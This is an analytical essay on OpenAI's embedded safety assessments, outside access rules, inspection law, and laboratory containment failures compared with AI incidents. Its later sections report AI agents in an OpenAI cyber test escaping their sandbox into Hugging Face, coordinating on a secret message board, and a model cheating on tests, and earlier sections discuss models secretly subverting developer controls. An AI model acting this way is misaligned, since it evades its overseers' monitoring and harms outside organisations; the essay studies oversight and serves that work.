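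OpenAI announced its new programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who train and use them. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI wrote about the assessors' tasks, and Transluce published its own terms.

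| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help OpenAI find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
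| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar faults | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |

The assessors have different amounts of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces six weeks for its staff, starting in early December. A fuller assessment will follow in early 2027 if Transluce and OpenAI can agree on the details.

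Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

All but the last are claims that something is absent. The claim about internal use is the easiest to check against records, because OpenAI keeps transcripts of what its models did and Apollo Research can search them. A search that finds nothing proves more when it covers more of the record. Suppose the assessors read 3,000 transcripts, chosen at random from a million, and find no subversion. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of transcripts read), they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the million, or 1,000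 transcripts, contain any. This assumes that the assessors would recognise subversion when they read it, which is why the claim about detection matters so much.

Apollo Research can start from behaviour that OpenAI's own monitors have already flagged. This finds suspicious cases much faster than random reading, but only the kinds that the monitors can detect. An assessor who wanted to find what the monitors miss would also need to read at random.

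METR has more freedom, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, run its own searches and try to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed in October (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another review of OpenAI's monitoring.

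### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can then say publicly whether the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected the results. This list would be more useful to outside readers than a general assurance of independence, because it shows what the assessors could not examine.

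A stricter rule covers models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce will work with at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If the team found that an unreleased model lied to its supervisors, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Outsiders can test released models in other ways, so the rule keeps the public from seeing the results that nobody else could supply.

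The committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. However, every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI and its foundation.

Apollo Research plans two public reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, a right that METR and Redwood Research did not have in their summer review. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from the assessors for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

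A separate rule covers what Apollo Research learns from staff. It may publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the assessors can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in March, the assessors could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what they found. Without access to the logs, they would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, they could report the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions.

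There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be wrong or know only some of the facts, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a remark over lunch does not. But the attestation is still the company's own word. The rule also gives OpenAI control over the evidence most likely to be new to an assessor, who would have less need of the engineer if they already knew where to look in the logs. The right to report a refusal is therefore an important protection, although readers of a report that mentions three refusals would have to guess what was behind them.

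Financial ties also complicate independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be valuable to OpenAI, but outsiders should treat its findings more like a consultant's than an inspector's.

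### The dispute over employee-level access

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Several researchers have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

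OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, though Apollo Research can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo Research, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't raise a safety concern this way without OpenAI hearing of it. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The approved list probably makes this harder, because OpenAI will tend to choose people who know the agreed subject well, and the outsiders' blind spots are outside that subject.

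Mother Jones objected that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors examine and has given each of them different terms. It contrasted this with what METR said in October, that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

A spokesperson explaining OpenAI's approach told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to current safety claims. OpenAI also expects the assessors to find failures it had not anticipated,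 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues share this concern, because someone who works in an office for months will see things by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. These precautions would protect secrets without letting the company decide which employees may speak. Secrecy is a much stronger justification for OpenAI's redactions and supervised devices than for its approved list.

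The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks people should welcome it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act and it chose credible partners. Both judgements seem fair. Transluce will learn far more from six weeks with raw reasoning, internal transcripts and safety cases than any outsider could through a public account, though less than an employee would.

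### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Amodei's pledge was broader than Altman's in that he committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. The company had also let METR attack its monitoring, which no other developer had yet allowed. One of its own staff proposed the exercise.

METR's review of Anthropic's research automation drew on the company's private report. It shows that an assessor can use non-public information to contradict a company, at least where the company has agreed to publication. The review did not require anyone to work in Anthropic's offices, so some of what critics want from embedded assessments depends more on the right to publish than on the right to enter the company's offices.

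Deep access to internal systems also lets a reviewer check the data behind a report. From the report alone, she can question the reasoning behind a growth figure, but she cannot tell whether the count left out a failed project. To find out, she would have to read the project records or ask the people who kept them.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for judging such reviews, with four levels of assurance that range from heavy reliance on the company to ruling out serious deception. They describe the lowest level, AAL-1, as the best existing practice at the start of 2026, and recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the risks of the company as a whole.

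OpenAI's new assessors meet part of this description. They will see a great deal of non-public material and can check some statements against transcripts and models, but each covers one part of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one component. For example, METR might find that OpenAI's monitors worked well on its largest training run without learning whether another team was running agents with no monitor. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover computing hardware and how a company makes safety decisions, but none of OpenAI's four assessments focuses mainly on either.

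The scale describes how much confidence an audit deserves, and a company can fail an audit at any level. An AAL-1 report of a serious fault would be more useful to a regulator than a clean AAL-2 report on an unimportant question. An inspector who reads that a company has reached an assurance level should therefore ask what the auditors examined and what they found.

Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors from the pressure that METR described. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They recommend that an independent body, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, oversee the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. The paper's many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo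 Research and Transluce, who would gain work if companies followed its advice.

### Seven design questions

In September 2026, before OpenAI announced its terms, Charnock and colleagues divided the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. Their recommendations are useful for judging the programme that followed:

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's first phase |
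|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security limits on those agents, and model alignment | Mostly alignment and monitoring |
| How do they gather information? | With the same access as employees who do similar work | Selected models and records; approved staff; no internal Slack |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
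| When do they come? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | At agreed times |
| Which terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | A separate agreement with each assessor |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights of redaction | Reports on each assessment, with redactions of confidential information |
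| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government | Transluce can go to executives and the board's safety committee |

The length of a visit matters because a company can prepare for a six-week visit by finishing its documentation and postponing risky work, as a laboratory can before an announced inspection. Keeping this up all year would be harder. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments as an option, but they recommend continuous presence, which would make surprise visits largely unnecessary.

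Continuous access also lets an assessor who finds a hole in the monitoring attack the monitoring again after the company says it has closed the hole, instead of taking the company's word. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the company publish which recommendations it accepts, with a plan and regular progress reports.

An evaluator who stays for years may come to see the company's problems as its staff do, and may depend on its goodwill for daily cooperation. Rotating evaluators and having a second organisation check their work would reduce this risk, though the evaluators would be less familiar with the company. Charnock and colleagues expect that several organisations will have to take part anyway, because few have all the expertise needed.

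### What the law lets an inspector demand

On-site reviews are routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production, as Charnock and colleagues note, but inspectors in those industries have much stronger legal rights than inspectors at AI companies. American regulations require a nuclear plant to give the government's resident inspectors immediate access equal to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors of select agent laboratories may enter at any time.

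The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It may require a developer to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk at European level, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

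A developer that refuses to let the Commission test its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can therefore require the kind of testing that METR can do only with the developer's agreement.

The European Commission has clearer powers to examine a model than to examine the company that developed it. The AI Act's article on evaluations does not mention private interviews with staff or working from the developer's offices. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. A company could therefore dispute the Commission's right to examine a model that only its own staff use. METR looked for the risk of rogue deployments in this kind of internal use.

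Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, and the developer still arranges the evaluation.

Illinois will require something closer to an inspection of the company. From 2028, its law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. Under the law, these developers must publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and their protections against them. An auditor could confirm that the framework exists and compare it with the company's records. But the audit need not assess whether the company's thresholds are sensible or its tests good enough, and the developer chooses the auditor.

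California relies mainly on disclosure under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The summaries give the state information about internal models that the public lacks, but developers write them, and the Act does not entitle officials to test the models.

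The Act also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Such an employee at OpenAI could take a concern to the state's attorney general without the company's consent, even if she could not discuss it freely with Apollo Research.

A court can compel a company to disclose more than any of these rules can. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case could reveal internal messages that no embedded assessor has seen. But litigation is slow and concerns past events, and a settlement may leave much of the evidence sealed.

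OpenAI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as one reason for its new programme. In that voluntary accord, the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor who thought that six weeks and an approved list of staff fell short of the accord could complain to OpenAI's safety committee or in public, but could not use the accord to force the company to give more access.

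## Failures that earlier checks missed: cases in both fields

Several American select agent laboratories had serious failures even though federal inspectors could enter them at any time and, in some cases, had visited shortly before. Legal access was therefore not enough. Judging what a better inspection would have added requires knowing what people had checked beforehand, what failed and who noticed first.

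### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select agent list, into an airborne mist. Some of it got into her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber, and nobody noticed. CDC inspectors came for a routine visit thirteen days later. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), testimony to Congress by the chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the inspectors recorded 47 departures from the rules but none of the violations that later made the case notorious.

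The researcher was experienced, but she usually worked with tuberculosis bacteria, for which her loose-fitting glasses were adequate. Nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first thought she had flu. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April.

The university had to report the infection to the CDC immediately but did not do so for a year. GAO staff visited in November 2006, met all the key officials who knew about the case, and asked whether any worker had ever been exposed to a select agent, but nobody mentioned the infection. The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit group in Austin, found the case in documents it had obtained under freedom of information law and pressed the university until it reported it.

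The CDC stopped the *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all the university's work with select agents on 30 June, the first time it had done this to a whole organisation. In late July it sent 18 investigators for a much closer inspection. *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), from CIDRAP News at a University of Minnesota infectious disease centre, reports that they found unapproved experiments, at least seven cases in which people without approval had access to select agents, three missing vials and an aerosol chamber that opened directly into the laboratory.

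No inspector could have found the infection in February, because the researcher herself did not know about it. But two of the underlying faults already existed. The university was not authorised to make *Brucella* airborne, and the researcher was not approved to work with it. An inspector who asked which experiments had used the chamber that month and checked them against the university's registration would have had a good chance of finding both. The other violations may have arisen after the visit.

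Rhodes dates the routine inspection to 22 February in his main account and to April 2006 in his conclusion. The February date is more specific and he repeats it, so it is probably right. If the inspectors came in April, they had less excuse, because a staff member was ill by then and they could have asked about her.

University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. They also disputed blood tests in which several other workers had raised antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, arguing that one of these workers had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. The CDC thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. The university then told the CDC that it would count an exposure only once symptoms appeared. Only about half the people who catch *Coxiella* ever show symptoms, so this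 rule would have missed about half of all infections even if everyone had followed it honestly.

At a congressional hearing in October 2007, a GAO official said that CDC inspectors depend on documents and honest incident reports, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007). The CDC's representative said that inspectors needed to interview more people and read a broader range of records. Both changes would have helped at Texas A&M, although interviews help little if every official keeps quiet, as they did with GAO.

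Texas A&M University offered to pay a $1 million fine, the largest up to then for select agent violations (CIDRAP News, *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, 2008). HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* records a settlement for the same sum with "a Texas University". One allegation, which the university contested, was that its Responsible Official had not made sure that staff corrected the faults found at annual inspections. If that is true, the inspections had found real problems and the failure was in the follow-up.

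### Sound filters and leaking drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle near Pirbright in Surrey developed foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among livestock. Scientists did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, but the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine manufacturer Merial were both using it at a site they shared in Pirbright. Spratt (2007), in the government-commissioned *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, concluded that the virus had almost certainly come from one of the two organisations.

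The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found no fault in the negative pressure or exhaust filtration at either organisation, although it had concerns about how the institute tested its HEPA filters. The defects were in the shared drains, some perhaps 50 years old, that carried liquid waste from both organisations to a plant that treated it with caustic soda. A survey found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and manholes that might overflow. These would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain, but these drains were part of the containment.

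Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres and treated its waste with citric acid before releasing it into the pipes. Nobody had validated the acid treatment for the semi-solid debris left over from the process. Merial's site director thought that perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in the debris. Spratt's panel calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that virus, the two batches grown in July would have released about a billion infectious units. Working backwards, the debris would have contained

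10⁹ / 0.0001 = 10¹³,

or ten trillion units. A treatment that performed about as well as a HEPA filter would still have let a dangerous amount through, because Merial was working on such a large scale.

The agriculture department, Defra, inspected the institute every year and found it satisfactory overall in December 2006. At Merial, Defra shared inspections with the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, which checked the manufacturing process. The two agencies did not exchange reports, so neither could be sure the other had covered all of containment.

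Defra already knew about the drains, having corresponded with the institute and Merial about replacing them since 2003. In August 2004 it wrote to Merial that the treated waste was still potentially contaminated and needed containment. The replacement stalled over cost, the specification, and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. The institute's biosafety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus to enter the pipe. Defra also funded about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright, which Spratt's panel thought people could see as a conflict of interest. An independent inspector who had the letters and the power to stop work might have forced a repair, and a survey like the one in 2007 would have given her the evidence.

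Investigators have only inferred how the virus travelled from the site to the farm. The outbreak strain differed from Merial's stock at five positions in the genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to identify the source. No experiment proved that live virus had leaked into the soil, though the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) also judged a leak of contaminated waste water likely. Spratt's panel thought the pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak. It suggested that heavy rain around 20 July might have brought virus to the surface, where construction vehicles could have picked it up. Cameras had logged about 1,000 vehicle movements on and off the site during the period when the cattle probably caught the disease.

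Eight farms had infected animals by the end of September. A second accidental leak followed in November, when everyone at Pirbright already knew about the drains, according to The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008). Iain Anderson, who led a later review, blamed "a creeping degradation of standards" and poor communication.

### Anthrax that passed its test at Dugway

Staff at Dugway Proving Ground, a military test site in Utah, used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores, then sent the supposedly dead spores to other laboratories. On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live ones, as Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) recounts. Investigators first counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores. The final count, according to GAO, was 575 live shipments from Dugway to 194 laboratories and contractors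 since 2004. The samples came from 17 lots and went to every American state and nine foreign countries, according to the U.S. Army.

Dugway's procedure already included testing the irradiated samples for surviving spores. A Pentagon review panel considered this test's failure to detect live spores the crucial misstep, CIDRAP News reported in *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. The panel also concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, it found the weaknesses in the protocols themselves, in radiation dosing, testing for survivors and preventing contamination.

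A simple example shows how a sample can pass such a test. Suppose a vial still contains ten live spores, and the tester tries to grow bacteria from 5% of its contents. The chance that this portion contains no live spore is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so about six in ten such vials would pass. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Dugway's method.) The tester could do everything correctly and sign an accurate record each time.

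An inspector who compared the staff's work with the protocol would have found nothing wrong either. She would have had to ask for evidence that the protocol worked, such as how the dose related to the number of spores and the smallest number of surviving spores the test could detect. She could also have sent some finished vials to an independent laboratory for testing. Other military laboratories that held dangerous agents also used protocols that nobody had validated for the purpose, and inspectors visited some irregularly or not at all.

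The recipients might have caught the error sooner. If each live shipment had a 1% chance of prompting a complaint, the chance of no complaints from 500 shipments would have been about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Most recipients evidently trusted the label, which was reasonable for any one of them but left the sender's test as the only check.

GAO notes that the Army's investigation, which ended in December 2015, found too little evidence to identify a single point of failure. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that the Army criticised a former commander of the laboratory for a "complacent atmosphere" and for playing down the severity of earlier incidents. Reports that minimised those incidents would have given an inspector a reason to look elsewhere, when the incidents themselves were a good reason to question Dugway's methods.

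### The suspension at Fort Detrick

Inspectors stopped work at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which studies Ebola virus, anthrax and other pathogens. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019, and the Federal Select Agent Program suspended the institute's registration on 18 July, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019).

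*Van Hollen seeks answers on safety issues at Fort Detrick*, from the senator's office, quotes press reports that gave several reasons. Staff had failed to follow local procedures, workers in the containment laboratories lacked periodic recertification training, and the waste water decontamination system did not meet federal standards. The television station ABC7 later obtained CDC documents that labelled some of the violations "serious", including several in work with infected monkeys. The CDC allowed some work to resume in November and, after another visit, fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020. According to the U.S. Army, employees and the public were never at risk.

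This is the clearest laboratory case of inspectors finding faulty practices and stopping the work before anyone was known to have fallen ill. But they already had a strong reason to look, because floods in May 2018 had overwhelmed the 65-year-old plant that sterilised the laboratories' waste water. The institute switched to chemical treatment, which required many changes to its equipment and procedures, and those changes led to the 2019 suspension.

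The journalist Alison Young's *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* describes the earlier inspections, which had gone less well. Staff at the base had known for some time that the plant's basement tanks leaked at the top, so they tried to keep them only half full. The head of the CDC's select agent program said federal inspectors had visited the plant every year and observed no problems. He had spent eight years at the institute in charge of its compliance with the same rules, and said he had not known about the corrosion or leaks.

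Eight days after the flood began, an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons (about 7,600 to 11,400 litres) of unsterilised waste water towards a storm drain. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, reported it that morning. Workers checked twice, saw no leak and did nothing. The base responded only after the employee sent photographs the following Wednesday.

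The evidence that no pathogen escaped is weak. The institute took five swabs, about a week after the spill and after rain had diluted any pathogen there. It also cited tests showing enough disinfectant in its drains, but staff had run them in empty laboratories, and the institute did no others between January 2015 and March 2022. After the spill, the CDC set up a task force and a new policy for inspecting wastewater systems. Eleven years earlier, Rhodes had described the leaking pipes at Pirbright to Congress and warned that drainage and waste treatment had to be secure.

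### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *What happened*, dates the intrusion to 11 July. Hugging Face detected it and, in an account published on 16 July, blamed autonomous AI agents. Willison notes that the company did not know at the time which model the agents were using. On 21 July the public learned that the models were OpenAI's.

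The agents had started in an OpenAI test of cyber ability. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the campaign lasted roughly four and a half days and included about 17,600 recovered actions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal research prototype. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board as they tried to do well on the test.

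OpenAI had meant the sandbox to hold them. A leak test beforehand might have found the hole, since the company found many others when it searched afterwards. An inspector who relied on paperwork would probably have passed the sandbox, much as Defra's inspectors found Pirbright satisfactory.

A campaign that lasted for days also suggests a failure of monitoring. An inspector could test monitoring with a drill like the one for customer accounts, using a harmless program that imitates a rule-breaking agent. A fast response would limit the harm from undiscovered leaks in the sandbox, though the drill would not show where those leaks are. After the incident, researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable, according to Axios.

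Outsiders examined the case closely only afterwards, when two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. To read all 70,000 messages in that time, each of the three would have had to read about 3,900 a day, so they must have relied on searching, sampling or software. The CDC sent six times as many people to Texas A&M.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had reached real organisations from misconfigured tests, so OpenAI was not the only developer whose tests had affected outsiders. Misconfigurations are the easiest faults of this kind to find before a model is introduced, because a basic leak test can reveal an unintended connection.

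### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research argues that it could not. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The article was published three days after the public learned of OpenAI's part. Some evaluators quoted in it want outside testing during training instead of just before release.

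The argument is convincing for the research prototype. Tests before release protect the public from a model that a company is about to sell, but the prototype did its damage during the company's own test, before there was a finished product. A rule requiring outside testing before release would not yet have applied to it.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the argument is weaker. Weeks before the intrusion, METR's June test of the finished model had already caught it cheating unusually often, a warning that it would break a test's rules to score well. But METR's tasks measured skill at software work, so they could not show whether OpenAI's sandbox would hold or how large numbers of agents would behave together. Finding the leak would still have required inspecting the sandbox.

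A more ambitious test of the model's cyber ability would have been expensive. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy such flaws on a market where Russia and North Korea bid up prices. Ten flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Apollo Research (2026) had separately argued in May that evaluators should be allowed to examine a model's internal workings, because models may recognise a test and behave better in it. That problem does not explain the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents misbehaved during a test.

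Testing during training would give earlier warning and cover models that never go on sale. It would also mean running more tests on models whose abilities nobody has yet measured, and the intrusion began in a test. The safe order is to test the containment before the model. In June 2007, lightning struck in and around the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. The building lost main and backup power for an hour, and the system that kept its rooms at negative pressure stopped. Nobody had noticed that builders on an adjacent site had cut a buried grounding cable. The accident did no harm because the CDC had not yet brought in any live pathogens. It also prompted an investigation that found similar damage to the grounding of the building that housed the CDC's older BSL-4 laboratories.

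Apollo Research tests models for developers, so it would gain work if companies accepted its argument. OpenAI has since accepted part of it. The assessment the two agreed on in November covers checkpoints and unreleased models as well as finished ones.

### Three kinds of fault

Most of the cases combined a fault that a test could have found with failures of procedure and of disclosure:

| Case | Fault that a test or survey could find | Fault in procedures | Fault in disclosure |
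|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M | Aerosol chamber that opened into the laboratory | Unapproved experiment; no *Brucella* training | Infection not reported for a year |
| Pirbright | Defective drains | Acid treatment not validated for debris | Regulators did not exchange reports; one biosafety officer did not know about live virus in the pipe |
| Dugway | Live spores in finished samples | Weak methods for killing spores and finding survivors | Earlier incidents played down |
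| Fort Detrick | Leaking tanks | Local procedures not followed; training out of date | Known leaks that federal inspectors apparently never heard about |
| Hugging Face | Sandbox that did not hold | Monitoring that did not stop the agents quickly | Victim could not identify the source for days |

The physical faults were mostly where one organisation's responsibility ended. Two organisations shared the Pirbright drains. At Fort Detrick, the base's public works staff ran the sterilisation plant, and the institute only sent its waste there. Builders on a neighbouring site cut the cable in Atlanta. An inspector who goes from room to room with a checklist can easily miss faults like these. She would do better to follow everything that leaves the laboratory, such as air, water, waste, samples and people, until it is harmless or someone else has formally taken charge of it. At an AI company, that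 would mean following every connection out of the test environment, including those that another team or a supplier manages.

Inspectors need to check both whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures are right. At Texas A&M the staff broke the rules, which an inspector could find by comparing records or watching them work. At Dugway the staff followed the rules, but the rules were wrong, so a perfect record of compliance was misleading. An audit of an AI company that checks only whether staff followed the company's policy would find a problem like Texas A&M's but miss one like Dugway's.

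Disclosure is the hardest thing for an inspector to check, because she is looking for information that people have chosen not to record or send. In several of these cases, someone outside the organisation at fault was the first to alert the authorities or the public. A campaign group exposed Texas A&M, sick cattle revealed the leak at Pirbright, a customer found the live anthrax, a neighbour photographed the spill at Fort Detrick, and Hugging Face detected its own intruder. Inspectors therefore need a way for outsiders and junior staff to reach them without the organisation's permission. OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research do not give its employees such a way.

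Publicity can discourage or encourage laboratories to disclose accidents. Rhodes reported that institutions may keep infections quiet because they fear bad publicity and losing research funds. Edward Hammond, who directed the Sunshine Project, thought publicity was a stronger deterrent than the fine, and claimed that other laboratories sent the CDC many more reports after his group exposed Texas A&M. These accounts can both be true if people expect to suffer more for hiding an accident than for having one. Witnesses at the 2007 hearing favoured a no-fault system like the one in aviation, where investigators analyse a mistake without blaming the person who reports it.

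### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases are famous largely because earlier checks missed something, so they don't show that inspections usually fail. Suppose that laboratories have 100 serious faults in a decade, that inspectors find 90 and have them corrected, and that the other 10 cause accidents that reach the newspapers. A reader who studied only the accidents would conclude that inspectors had missed every fault.

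The opposite mistake is also possible, because some accidents never become known. Rhodes told Congress that no federal agency knew how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the country had. The experts he consulted said nobody knew whether the Texas A&M incidents were "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". Calculating a rate for AI companies would require knowing how many tests developers run with capable agents and how many of those tests an agent got out of, including cases that caused no visible harm. Two disclosures in one month could mean that such incidents are common, that companies had just started looking for them, or that news about one company prompted another to check.

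Regulators could estimate how common serious hidden faults are in laboratories by choosing some at random and examining each as thoroughly as the CDC examined Texas A&M in 2007. The estimate would still be rough. If they examined 20 randomly chosen organisations and found no such faults, the true rate could still plausibly be about 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), or roughly 30 of the 230 organisations on the American register at the end of 2024.
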